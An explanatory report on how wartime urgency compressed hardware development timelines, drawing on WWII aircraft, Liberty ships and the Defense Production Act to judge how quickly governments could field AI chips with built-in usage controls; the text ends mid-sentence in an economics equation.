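# Compressing hardware development timelines under wartime or pandemic urgency

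## What rushing a governed AI chip would involve

Hardware development is the work of turning a need for equipment into enough working units, delivered to the people who need them. For complicated equipment, this usually takes years. Governments have tried to do it much faster in wars and pandemics, for aircraft, cargo ships, vaccines, ventilators, armoured vehicles and artillery shells, and those attempts left a fairly good record of which parts of the work can be sped up. That record bears on how much of the normal lead time governments could remove if an accident, an attack or a sudden jump in AI capability convinced them that they urgently needed AI chips whose use they could check or limit.

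An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. A governed accelerator has hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in the chip or the equipment around it that verify or enforce rules about its use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a security module in the iPhone that blocks unauthorised applications. One governed accelerator might answer regular signals from servers in known places, so that officials could tell it had not left a permitted region. Another might slow down or stop once its licence ran out.

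CNAS notes that chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD already contain many of the parts a governed chip would need. But manufacturers rarely design those parts to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, and a government enforcing a rule against a rival state would have to assume it faces one.

### Six stages

Nearly all hardware passes through the same six stages, though organisations name them differently. In the requirement stage, someone writes down what the equipment must do and how many units the users need. Designers then work out how to build it, and a workshop or factory makes a few prototypes to find out whether the design works. Qualification is testing that shows the product meets its requirements and is reliable. During the ramp, production increases from the first units to the full rate. Fielding covers delivery, installation, training and spare parts.

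Two of these stages look unusual for a governed accelerator. The requirement is partly political, since somebody has to decide which rule the chip will enforce and against whom, and several governments may have to agree. Qualification has to include deliberate attack, because a licence check inside the chip must withstand people who are paid to defeat it. CNAS warns that mechanisms rushed out without prior research and testing may force a harsh choice between security and usability.

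### The critical path, and what overlap buys

For a hypothetical device, design takes nine months once the money is available, prototypes three, qualification six, the ramp eight and fielding two. A construction firm builds the production line during the first 14 months. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible schedule. Here it consists of the five stages and takes 28 months. The production line is not on the critical path because it is ready at month 14 and isn't needed until qualification ends at month 18.

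Paying the builders to finish in ten months would therefore gain nothing. A crash programme that speeds up one stage is soon held back by another. Cutting design from nine months to three, for example, would shorten the schedule by only four months, because qualification would end at month 12 but production would have to wait for the line until month 14.

The other way to save time is to overlap stages, which shortens the schedule even if each stage takes as long as before. Qualification takes six months and the production ramp takes eight, so doing one after the other takes 14 months. If managers start the ramp two months into qualification, when the line is ready, both are done ten months after qualification began, which saves four months.

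Overlapping testing with production can waste output if a test fails. Suppose the last tests, in month six, expose a fault so serious that every unit built so far must be scrapped, and that correcting the design and repeating the tests takes three months. Both programmes then start ramping up production of the corrected design at month nine and finish at month 17, but the overlapped one has scrapped four months of production.

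| Plan | Finish if testing finds no fault | Finish if testing finds the fault | Production scrapped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 14 months | 17 months | None |
| Overlapped | 10 months | 17 months | 4 months' worth |

The value of overlapping the work depends on the probability *p* of such a fault. The sequential plan takes 14 + 3*p* months on average and the overlapped plan takes 10 + 7*p*, so overlap saves an average of 4(1 − *p*) months and scraps an average of 4*p* months of production. That is *p*/(1 − *p*) months of scrapped output for each month saved. If the chance of a fault is one in four, the buyer gains three months and scraps one month of output, which is a good trade in a war or a pandemic. If the chance is four in five, the buyer gains less than one month and scraps more than three.

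This arithmetic favours overlap because it assumes that the scrapped units used up nothing scarce and that nobody shipped a unit before the tests ended. If the first batch consumed the only available stock of some component, the overlapped programme could finish later than one that waited for the tests. Once faulty units are in service, the owner must recall them or accept the fault. A manufacturer can often correct software remotely, but it cannot rewire a finished chip. For a governed accelerator, the worst case is probably a fault that nobody notices, because governments would go on trusting a check that no longer works.

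### The tools of a crash programme

This kind of overlap is generally called concurrency, which means starting a later stage before an earlier one has finished. Any two stages can overlap, as when a factory orders machine tools while the drawings are still changing. At-risk production is a narrower term for manufacturing a product before approval and accepting the loss if it fails.

A buyer who fears failure can also pay for parallel candidates, which are rival designs developed at the same time until one works. If each design has an even chance of working and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one works rises from one in two with a single candidate to seven in eight with three. This makes starting over less likely, though it doesn't shorten any stage. The benefit shrinks quickly when the candidates share a weakness, as three chips would if they all relied on the same security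 circuit.

Other tools reduce the amount of work. One is to relax requirements, so that the buyer accepts a product that does less, lasts less long or costs more than the original specification allowed. This kind of compromise is already under discussion for governed accelerators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, argues that a chip need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, roughly the standard nuclear inspectors use. Another is to waive rules, which leaves the product unchanged but cuts procedures such as competitive bidding, permits, or reviews that normally happen one at a time.

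The remaining tools are money and legal force. In an advance purchase, the government commits to buying a product before anyone knows whether it works, so that the manufacturer can build a plant without risking its own money. A priority rating is a government order that makes suppliers fill one contract before others. It can shorten the wait for a component but not the time needed to make it. If a component spends ten weeks in a supplier's queue and twelve weeks in manufacture, a rating can save at most ten weeks.

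### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main legal source of priority ratings in the United States, and an important one for advance purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, purchases and purchase commitments to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers, including the power to arrange voluntary agreements among companies. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act against COVID-19. President Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited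 capacity, supply chains*.

Ratings come in two levels. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, a DO order takes precedence over all unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both unrated and DO orders. Orders at the same level rank equally. DO ratings are ordinary. The Department of Defense (2022) puts them on most of its contracts, while only the Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) cites a federal audit which found that agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. A DO rating would move governed accelerators ahead of chips for cloud companies, which account for most of the competing demand, but not ahead of a missile programme that needed the same parts.

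A supplier must normally accept a rated order and may not charge extra for it, under rules that go back at least to the Code of Federal Regulations (2003). BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the scheme, gives the details in its guide, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024). The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must offer the earliest date it can meet. Suppliers can pass the rating down to their own suppliers. A new programme qualifies only after the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines in writing that it serves the national defence.

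The more serious limit is that, according to BIS, the system has no legal authority outside the United States, even over the foreign subsidiary of an American company. Foreign factories make many of the most advanced chips, so the US government would have to negotiate with them for priority.

As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Congress has always given the Act an expiry date. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a December 2025 extension to 30 September 2026. The stopgap budget law of September 2026, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the expiry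 date to 11 December.

A lapse in the Act would harm new work more than existing work. Ramish and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Haynes Boone, explain that rated contracts already in place would continue, and suppliers who delay other customers to fill them would still be protected from lawsuits. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress renewed the Act, so they could not use one to order a governed accelerator after a crisis.

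The same stopgap also bars the Pentagon, while it lasts, from using its funds to start producing an item that had no production money in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or to raise production rates above the 2026 level. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* singled out this restriction when the bill became law. Congress can make exceptions, but only by a vote. The Congressional Record text includes several for ships and one of up to $2.85 billion for national security systems.

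A longer-term bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. Under it, a President facing an AI crisis would have to declare an emergency before issuing ratings. The delay would be short if the danger were obvious, but it could be long if officials disagreed about whether there was a crisis.

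### Four dates

Claims about fast programmes are hard to compare because people measure from different starting points to different end points. Four dates make the comparison fair. The need date is when someone responsible first formally recognised the requirement. The go-ahead is when the programme received the money and authority to develop or buy. The first unit is when the first item fit for actual use was delivered, which excludes prototypes. The useful quantity is when enough items were in service to serve the purpose.

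In the example of the invented device, officials recognise the need ten months before they release the money. The factory delivers its first unit 19 months after the go-ahead, a month into the production ramp, and users have enough units at month 28.

| Clock starts at | Months to first unit | Months to useful quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Need date | 29 | 38 |
| Go-ahead | 19 | 28 |

A spokesman could truthfully call this a 19-month programme, although the people waiting for the equipment could count 38 months. The starting date also affects which improvements are visible. If an emergency cut the ten months of deliberation to one, users would get their equipment nine months sooner, but the time counted from the go-ahead would not change.

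None of the four dates reflects work done before the need date. A programme that starts with a finished design will seem much faster than one that starts from scratch, even if its engineers worked no faster, so a fair comparison also has to account for what already existed by that date.

For governed accelerators, the hardest date to set is the last one, when enough of them are in use to enforce a limit on AI training. A single lorry is useful the day it arrives, but a single governed accelerator does little to enforce a limit while many ungoverned chips, already sold, can do the same work. How many are needed depends on how fast new chips replace old ones, or on whether governments can take the old ones out of use. Replacing or removing the old chips may take longer than the engineering. One estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years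 for sufficiently wide deployment.

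## American combat aircraft in the Second World War

American factories built almost 300,000 military aircraft between July 1940 and August 1945. The programme cost almost $45 billion, about a quarter of what the United States spent on munitions. The industry produced about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them for the military. In 1944 it produced more than 96,000 military aircraft, and these were generally much larger and more complex. The figures come from *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army Air Forces (AAF), which took over from the Army Air Corps in 1941.

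New types of aircraft arrived far more slowly. According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, another chapter of the same history, every aircraft the AAF fought with was in production or under development before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. A combat aircraft rarely went from conception to battle in under three years and often took five or more, despite intensive efforts to shorten the process.

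### Pre-war and wartime designs

Whether the Republic P-47 Thunderbolt and the North American P-51 Mustang are exceptions depends on which date is used for the start of the war. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aerospace industry, places the start of design work on the P-47 after Germany's victories of 1940. North American Aviation designed the P-51 in the same year for Britain, which was already at war. Both are wartime designs if the war is dated from September 1939, but pre-war designs if it is dated from Pearl Harbor, as the official historians do. Potter (2024), in *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years*, uses June 1940 as the cutoff and finds that designers had already begun work on nearly every type that the United States built in large numbers.

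Each aircraft's development time is a better test than the label. The official history gives dates for six types that companies began between September 1939 and January 1941, when Europe was at war and the United States was rearming.

| Aircraft | Work began | First flight | Production aircraft | In combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-26 medium bomber | September 1939 (contract) | November 1940 | Early 1941 | 1942 |
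| B-29 heavy bomber | January 1940 (specifications) | September 1942 | July 1943 | 1944 |
| P-47 fighter | 1940 (design) | May 1941 | December 1941 | April 1943 |
| B-32 heavy bomber | September 1940 (contract) | September 1942 | 1944 | 1945 |
| P-61 night fighter | November 1940 (design) | May 1942 | Late 1943 | 1944 |
| A-26 light bomber | January 1941 (design) | July 1942 | September 1943 | 1944 |

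The quickest of these took about three years to reach combat, and the B-32 took almost five. The P-51 was developed more quickly at first. British squadrons were flying it no later than the autumn of 1942, when an American attaché in London called it one of the best fighter airframes of the war. Its designers had a head start because Curtiss, the maker of the older P-40, gave them useful technical data.

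The AAF took longer to benefit. Its planners had assumed before the war that heavy bombers could defend themselves, and later that no fighter could fly far enough to escort them. They showed little interest in the P-51 until late 1942, when engineers began testing it with the British Merlin engine and the AAF ordered about 2,200. The first AAF group equipped with the new version reached Britain in November 1943 and flew its first long escort mission in December. Engineering and production took about a year, but much of the earlier delay came from not recognising the need for a long-range escort. General Henry Arnold, the AAF's commander, admitted after the war that the late start was the service's own fault.

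A simpler conversion of the P-51 also took about a year. The AAF decided in the spring of 1942 to turn it into a dive bomber, and had two groups equipped by early 1943. A new design could be developed nearly as quickly if it was simple enough. The CG-4A cargo glider, which was made of wood and had no engine, went from a design competition in mid-1941 to service in the autumn of 1942.

Complex aircraft that companies started after Pearl Harbor generally missed the war. Hughes began a long-range reconnaissance aircraft, the F-11, in October 1943 and did not deliver one until well after the fighting ended. Republic started a rival in early 1944, which the Army Air Forces eventually dropped. Jet fighters were late too. Lockheed built the first XP-80 jet in less than five months in 1943 and flew it in January 1944, but the type did not fight before Japan surrendered in August 1945. That time covered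 only the design and one prototype, and the aircraft still had to be qualified, produced in quantity and fielded.

### The B-29

The Air Corps had wanted a very long-range bomber since at least 1933. In 1938 it asked for money to develop one with a pressurised cabin and a range of 4,000 miles. The War Department refused that August because it wanted to restrict new development to aircraft that supported ground troops. President Roosevelt began advocating air power that autumn, which removed the objection. Manufacturers received specifications for the new bomber in January 1940. On 6 September 1940 the Air Corps signed contracts for experimental models with Boeing, for the B-29, and with Consolidated, for the B-32.

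The Army Air Forces placed the first large production order for the B-29 in 1941 and had contracts for 1,644 aircraft by the time the bomber first flew in September 1942. Boeing's existing plants were busy with the older B-17, so the programme needed new factories at Renton in Washington and Wichita in Kansas. Bell and Glenn L. Martin built more B-29s in new government-financed plants in Georgia and Nebraska.

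The official historians describe this as a gamble with scarce materials and factory space more than with money, which was plentiful. One B-29 airframe (the aircraft without its engines and equipment) used as much material by weight as 11 P-51 airframes. If the design had failed, the AAF would have gone without other aircraft it could have built instead.

Boeing delivered the first seven B-29s in July 1943, ten months after the first flight. The much smaller A-26 took 14 months to go from first flight to production, and the AAF had accepted only 21 by March 1944, almost 20 months after the first flight. Shortages of machine tools and, in the AAF's view, poor management at Douglas also delayed the A-26, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that ordering early saved the B-29 programme at least several months.

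Saving time left the B-29's engineering unfinished. According to Potter, flight tests led to 900 design changes before large-scale production began. The Wright R-3350 engine was the worst problem, and for three years after the 1941 order, work to correct its defects kept disrupting plans to use the bomber. Factories delivered B-29s that were not ready for combat, and workers elsewhere had to fix them. One centre in Birmingham, Alabama, employed 8,000 to 9,000 people and devoted most of its capacity to the B-29. In March and April 1944, mechanics at airfields in Kansas did emergency work on the first bombers so that they could leave for Asia. Crews began bombing in June, and *The Production Record* describes this combat use as, in effect, the B-29's service testing.

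December 1944 is a reasonable date for the useful quantity. By then, combat experience had removed the AAF's doubts about the B-29, and Arnold's staff advised that they no longer needed another bomber in reserve.

| Clock starts at | Months to first deliveries (July 1943) | Months to useful quantity (December 1944) |
|---|---|---|
| War Department refuses funds, August 1938 | 59 | 76 |
| Specifications, January 1940 | 42 | 59 |
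| Experimental contracts, September 1940 | 34 | 51 |

The table makes the B-29 programme look faster than it was, because the aircraft that Boeing delivered in July 1943 were not fit for combat. The first combat-ready bombers arrived in the spring of 1944, about three and a half years after the contracts. That was still fast for such an ambitious aircraft. The AAF had accepted 3,763 B-29s by the end of August 1945.

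### Buying from drawings and buying insurance

The Air Corps had taken a similar risk with the B-26. In September 1939 it signed a production contract with Glenn L. Martin based on drawings, without waiting for a prototype. The first aircraft flew 14 months later, and deliveries began early in 1941.

The B-26 had problems from the first deliveries. It landed fast and had a series of accidents, some fatal, and airmen nicknamed it the "Widow Maker". By December 1941 the AAF had equipped only one combat group with it. In March 1942 Arnold appointed a board to decide whether production should continue. The board recommended a larger wing and other changes. Production stopped while the company made the changes and resumed in May, but the AAF again considered scrapping the aircraft in July and October. By the end of the year, after better training had taught pilots to handle it, units were flying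 it successfully in North Africa. The AAF eventually accepted 5,157 B-26s.

The absence of a prototype does not fully explain these problems. North American also put its B-25 into production without one, and pilots consistently liked that aircraft. The two companies both skipped the prototype and got very different results, as one would expect if each design had some chance of a serious fault. But North American did not rush the B-25, starting the design in February 1938 and beginning production three years later.

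The AAF kept the B-32 programme going mainly as insurance in case the B-29 failed. Consolidated received its contract on the same day as Boeing and flew its prototype in the same month. But flight tests of the B-32 revealed aerodynamic problems that required a redesign, and the AAF did not begin service tests until August 1944. The AAF ordered almost 2,000 B-32s during 1943 and 1944, but Consolidated had built 118 by the end of August 1945, and only 15 saw combat.

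Government aerodynamicists predicted in 1942 that the B-32 would fail, which angered Consolidated. In hindsight, the AAF should probably have listened to them, but it was still unsure about the B-29 and had good reason to want a second bomber. The plan's larger weakness was timing, because if the AAF had given up on the B-29 in 1943, the B-32 would not have been ready to replace it for at least another year. A backup that far behind the main programme can limit the damage from a failure, but it does little to protect the schedule.

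### From the first aircraft to the five-hundredth

According to Potter, most American combat aircraft of the war took two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and nearly all then took more than another year to reach the 500th. The 500th aircraft therefore usually came more than three years after the start of design, which agrees well with the official history.

Part of the second interval was spent building factories. A contributor to an aviation forum discussion of *Time from 1st Aircraft to 1,000th Aircraft* points out that some of the factories did not exist in 1939–41. A slow increase in production may therefore reflect the wait for a factory to be built as well as difficulty producing aircraft in it.

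Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft in one place, adjusting the parts until they fitted. *Problems of accelerating aircraft production during World War II*, a Harvard study by Lilley and colleagues (1946), explains that manufacturers had no experience of line production because it cost too much at peacetime volumes. By 1944 they had rearranged their equipment so that work moved through the plant in sequence. They also had to schedule thousands of parts to arrive on time and balance the lines that fed final assembly so that each produced the right number of components.

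Companies also ran short of managers. The five leading airframe makers employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* cites a study which concluded that the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the speed of expansion.

Ford's factory at Willow Run, Michigan, is the best-known example of a slow start. Ford had more experience of mass production than any aircraft company and planned from the beginning to build the B-24 heavy bomber on a full assembly line. Yet it entered production later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) reports that engineers from Convair, the bomber's original manufacturer, had to explain to Ford's engineers that, unlike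 with car wings, they could not enlarge or stretch the holes in aluminium parts to make them fit. Potter reports that drawings existed for only about 80 per cent of the aircraft and that many contradicted each other. Ford replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow.

Ford's Willow Run plant produced almost nothing for its first two years, and at one point the government considered taking it over. Ford then became so proficient that by 1945 only two of the country's five B-24 assembly lines were still building the bomber, according to General Aviation News. But by the time Willow Run reached high volume, the AAF's need had shifted from the B-24 to the larger B-29. An aircraft company using cruder methods would probably have served the AAF better at first.

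Once production lines were running, the labour needed per aircraft fell quickly. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 airframe in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Republic cut the labour for a P-47 from 22,200 hours to 9,100 over the same period.

### Changing aircraft after they left the factory

These figures leave out a lot of work. Manufacturers wanted the government to freeze designs, because an assembly line works best when every aircraft is the same. Combat units kept asking for changes, such as more fuel, more armour, new guns or new radar, and their needs differed between the Arctic, the desert and the Pacific. Making every change on the assembly line would have reduced output.

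The AAF responded by letting factories build a standard model and altering the aircraft at separate modification centres. The first centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Aircraft makers were too busy to run the centres, so the AAF turned to commercial airlines, which had maintenance shops. Twelve centres were working by July 1942, and 28 operated at one time or another. At their peak they employed more than 45,000 people. By 1944, two large AAF depots in Britain, with about 28,000 men, were also spending most of their effort on modifications.

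Potter estimates that the modification centres accounted for between a quarter and a half of all the labour that went into building military aircraft, partly because fitting a part inside a finished aircraft could take hundreds of hours when a factory could have done it in minutes. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 to build. The AAF accepted the extra labour because, according to its historians, any serious attempt to reduce it before 1944 would have delayed production too much. In the summer of 1944, when supply was secure, the AAF began moving more of the changes back onto the assembly line.

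The modification centres let the AAF start mass production before it had settled the design, so design changes did not hold up the production line. This worked only because a finished aircraft, unlike a finished chip, can be opened up and rebuilt.

### Productivity under pressure

Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that a surge in orders made American aircraft plants more productive. The effect was concentrated in plants that were already short of capacity, where fatigue and crowding might have been expected to lower efficiency.

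Earlier economists found that plants needed fewer hours per aircraft as they built more, and attributed this to experience. Some of this apparent learning came instead from the government choosing good plants, since the military tended to give orders to those it expected to deliver. In the working-paper version, Ilzetzki (2023) shows that production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive during the previous 12 months.

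To separate the two, Ilzetzki used manufacturers' monthly reports to the AAF, which covered 61 plants and 83 models. The reports give the direct labour hours spent on the last aircraft each plant delivered that month, including subcontractors' work on sub-assemblies. Ilzetzki divided the aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted demand on each production line from the national output of the same type at all other plants. For a B-17 line, the predictor was the number of bombers built at all other plants. The reasoning is that the balance between bombers and fighters depended on the fighting, not on the efficiency of any one plant.

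The main equation is, in simplified form:

*change in productivity from month t − 1 to month t + h = β × predicted demand in month t + controls*

Here *h* is the number of months after the rise in demand, and β measures how strongly productivity responds. The controls include the line's output in the previous six months, lasting differences between production lines, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given month.

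After a year, β was about one third, so a plant with 1 per cent more demand produced about a third of a per cent more per hour of labour. On that estimate, a plant asked for 10 per cent more aircraft would need 6 or 7 per cent more hours. Output relative to labour and floor space combined rose by a similar amount, so the gain did not come simply from adding buildings.

Ilzetzki then compared plants that used their capital more intensively than the median early in the war with plants that used it less intensively. For the same rise in demand, labour productivity grew about 60 per cent more in the busier plants, and output relative to labour and floor space grew about twice as much. The busier plants also moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside feeder plants within six months of a rise in demand. They were more likely to adopt line production, and their absenteeism rose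 less.

Chodorow-Reich (2021), in *Discussion*, a conference response to an earlier draft, explains why an effect like this is hard to prove. Physical productivity is difficult to measure, factories vary in how intensively they use their equipment, and causation can run in every direction. The later version addresses much of this by controlling for shift use. It also shows that plants ran their equipment for fewer hours in 1943, when productivity surged, than at the end of 1942. One weakness is that plants were not randomly assigned to be busy. The busy plants were older, for example, although adjusting for age made the difference slightly larger.

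The data count only hours worked in the factories, so factories could have looked more efficient by leaving work to the modification centres. Ilzetzki checked the few centres that served a single plant and found almost no relation between productivity growth in the plant and employment growth at the centre. This is evidence against such a shift, though the sample is small. The study gives good reason to think that heavy demand can speed up an increase in production. It covers only production lines that were already delivering aircraft, so it has no bearing on how quickly engineers can design or test a new aircraft.

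### Orders placed before the emergency

Much of the capacity behind the wartime surge came from foreign orders. Britain and France began ordering American aircraft in 1938, and by the end of 1939 they were awaiting delivery of about 2,500. In March 1940 Roosevelt let them buy the latest models, which would delay some deliveries to the Air Corps. In return, manufacturers had to improve their designs for the Air Corps at little or no extra cost, and the Allies promised to share data on how the aircraft performed in combat.

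The orders paid for factories as well as aircraft. By February 1941 Britain and France had committed about $123 million to expanding American plants and speeding up their production. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, their orders roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the enlarged US defence programme began in June 1940. The floor space of airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. The historians judge that British and French money brought peak aircraft production forward by as much as a year. They did not calculate this, but it is plausible given how long new plants took to become productive. Ilzetzki found that new floor space came into use about nine months after the money was spent on buildings.

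The United States had its own scheme for preparing manufacturers, called educational orders. These were small production contracts for items the military expected to run short of in a war. They gave a company practice in making an unfamiliar product and exposed problems with its tools while there was still time to fix them. The War Department began asking for such a programme in 1927, but Congress did not authorise it until June 1938.

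Aircraft makers opposed giving these orders to car companies, which they saw as future competitors, and the War Department deferred to them until 1940. Of the $34.5 million that Congress provided for fiscal years 1939 to 1941, the Air Corps received $14.5 million, none of it before 1940. In 1941, $11 million of the Air Corps' share went to Ford, Chrysler and Hudson to prepare them to make heavy bombers. Ford's later troubles at Willow Run are a weak test of whether such orders work, because the order came so late.

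Even after Germany overran France, disputes over profits and taxes delayed American aircraft contracts. In the summer of 1940 Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, but seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Congress had lowered the limit on aircraft makers' profits from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and the companies refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years, because they feared being left with empty buildings if the emergency ended early. In October Congress gave them most of what they wanted. In the meantime, the War Department let manufacturers buy tools and materials before their contracts were ready.

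The government eventually paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of the industry's expansion. It had provided nearly all the factory capacity it needed less than a year after the United States entered the war, but most of the companies had begun expanding well before Pearl Harbor.

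## Liberty ships, 1941 to 1945

The Liberty ship was a slow cargo vessel about 440 feet long, built to replace the merchant ships that German submarines were sinking. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) reports that 16 American yards delivered 2,580 of the standard model in four years, by far the longest production run of any ship design. By 1943 the best yards could finish one in about a month. Like most American combat aircraft, the ship was designed before the emergency, and nearly all the time saved was in production.

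### A borrowed design and an old engine

In September 1940 Britain organised a mission to order cargo ships in North America. The mission brought plans based on the *Dorington Court*, a steamer from a Sunderland yard whose designers had spent the 1930s developing economical hulls. In *Workhorse of the Fleet*, Bourneuf (1990) traced how the United States came to copy the British ship, using the files of the US Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding.

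Admiral Emory Land, chairman of the US Maritime Commission, wrote in November 1940 that any extra American ships should be faster standard types that would last 20 years. President Roosevelt disagreed, and on 28 December he authorised facilities to build 200 emergency ships. In early January the Commission's staff took four days to draw up an American alternative to the British design, with straighter lines that would have been easier to build. Land's deputy, Admiral Howard Vickery, chose the British design. Nobody had tested the American hull at sea, and the naval architects Gibbs & Cox were already redrawing the British plans. Richard Neilson, a naval architect interviewed for MarineLink's *Ugly Ducklings & Steaming the Way to Victory in WWII*, says that the way to build quickly is to use what is already proven.

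The Commission could not get turbines, so it chose a triple-expansion steam engine, a type that shipbuilders had first fitted in 1880 and that American engineers regarded as archaic. It drove the ship at about 11 knots. Its great advantage was that companies with little other war work could make it. The firm that built the engines for Britain's own order of 60 ships had made hardly any marine engines since 1922, yet it delivered the first one about six months after signing the contract.

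Even a proven design needed a lot of adaptation. British engine builders left many details to workshop practice, so Gibbs & Cox and the engine makers had to turn 80 working drawings into about 550. The American Bureau of Shipping, which inspects and certifies ships, recommended cutting the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27. The Commission also relaxed about 35 of its own standards. The original specification had no gyrocompass, fire detection system or mechanical ventilation, but the Commission later restored some of the omitted equipment.

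The first Liberty ship entered service on 30 December 1941. The date when production reached a useful quantity is less clear, because the target rose from 200 ships to 312 by April 1941 and went much higher after Pearl Harbor. September 1942 is a reasonable choice. That month, the Commission's yards first delivered more than a million tons of carrying capacity, equal to over 90 Liberties, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945).

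| Clock starts at | Months to first ship (December 1941) | Months to useful quantity (September 1942) |
|---|---|---|
| British mission organised, September 1940 | 15 | 24 |
| Roosevelt authorises the yards, December 1940 | 12 | 21 |
| First contract, March 1941 | 10 | 18 |

The B-29 took 34 months to get from contract to first deliveries, and those aircraft were not ready for combat. The Liberty ship took less than a third of that time because its designers had little left to invent. The Commission had to wait longer for a better ship, the Victory, a 17-knot cargo ship with a turbine. It decided to build the Victory in 1943, and the first one was not launched until January 1944.

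### Building the yards and the ships together

The United States had too few shipyards, so building new ones was on the critical path. Vickery told Congress in 1942 that a new yard took about a year to get "really producing". But the yards used concurrency, laying their first keels while contractors were still putting up cranes and workshops.

A yard's output depended on how many ways it had, the sloping berths where workers assembled hulls, and how long each hull occupied one. Traditional shipbuilders did most of the work on the ways. The new yards moved much of it to open ground nearby, where workers welded steel plates into large sections that cranes lifted onto the ways. Welding was easier on the ground because workers could turn a plate to a convenient angle or use an automatic machine. Welding also avoided drilling and lining up thousands of rivet holes. After a hull was launched, workers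 usually laid another keel in its place within a day, while outfitters finished the launched ship at a dock.

The California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles shows how much difference a finished yard made. Calship began building its yard in January 1941 and laid the first keel in May. The first ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour. In June 1943 Calship delivered the *Finley Peter Dunne* after 31 days and 406,000 hours, the yard's record for both. Thompson gives comparable figures for the four largest yards, but the ship count for Bethlehem-Fairfield comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

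| Yard | Liberty ships | Days, first ship | Days, record | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 273 | 31 | 1,735,000 | 406,000 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 351 | 159 | 7 | 1,164,000 | 302,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 384 | 244 | 28 | 1,199,000 | 412,000 |
| Oregon | 330 | 253 | 20 | 1,058,000 | 294,000 |

The seven-day ship from Richmond was a publicity stunt, built under exceptional conditions. The yard's next-fastest ship took 25 days. Official building times began when workers laid the keel, so a yard could record a very short time by preparing more of the ship beforehand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that yards with the largest cranes could build entire deckhouses before the keel was laid. The Bureau's tables give 21 days as the shortest time for any Liberty ship, so they apparently exclude the stunt. One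 yard in those tables, evidently Richmond No. 2 because its total of 351 deliveries matches, averaged 41 days per ship.

Typical build times fell almost as sharply. In the nine yards that built at least 100 Liberties, the first ship took an average of 237 days, ships 41 to 50 took 59 days, and ships 91 to 100 took 51. Most of the reduction in calendar time therefore came within each yard's first 50 ships.

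American yards built ships quickly, but they used more labour per ship than British yards. The leaders of the British mission reported that a ship of this type took 336,000 hours of direct labour in Britain. The first North American versions took about 600,000, and the Richmond yard that built for Britain eventually reduced this to 375,000. The United States got its ships sooner by building more yards and hiring more people. Employment in American shipyards, including those working for the navy, rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943.

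### Experience or equipment

Economists have argued for decades about why the labour needed per ship fell so fast. In 1945, Allan Searle found that the hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent each time a yard doubled the total number of ships it had built. Twenty years later, Rapping attributed the improvement to learning by doing, meaning that workers and managers got better through practice. They had much to learn because the yards had hired people with no experience of shipbuilding, including many of the managers.

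Rapping estimated an equation for 15 yards, which in simplified form is:

*monthly output = A × e^(λt) × ways^α × labour hours^β × cumulative output^γ*

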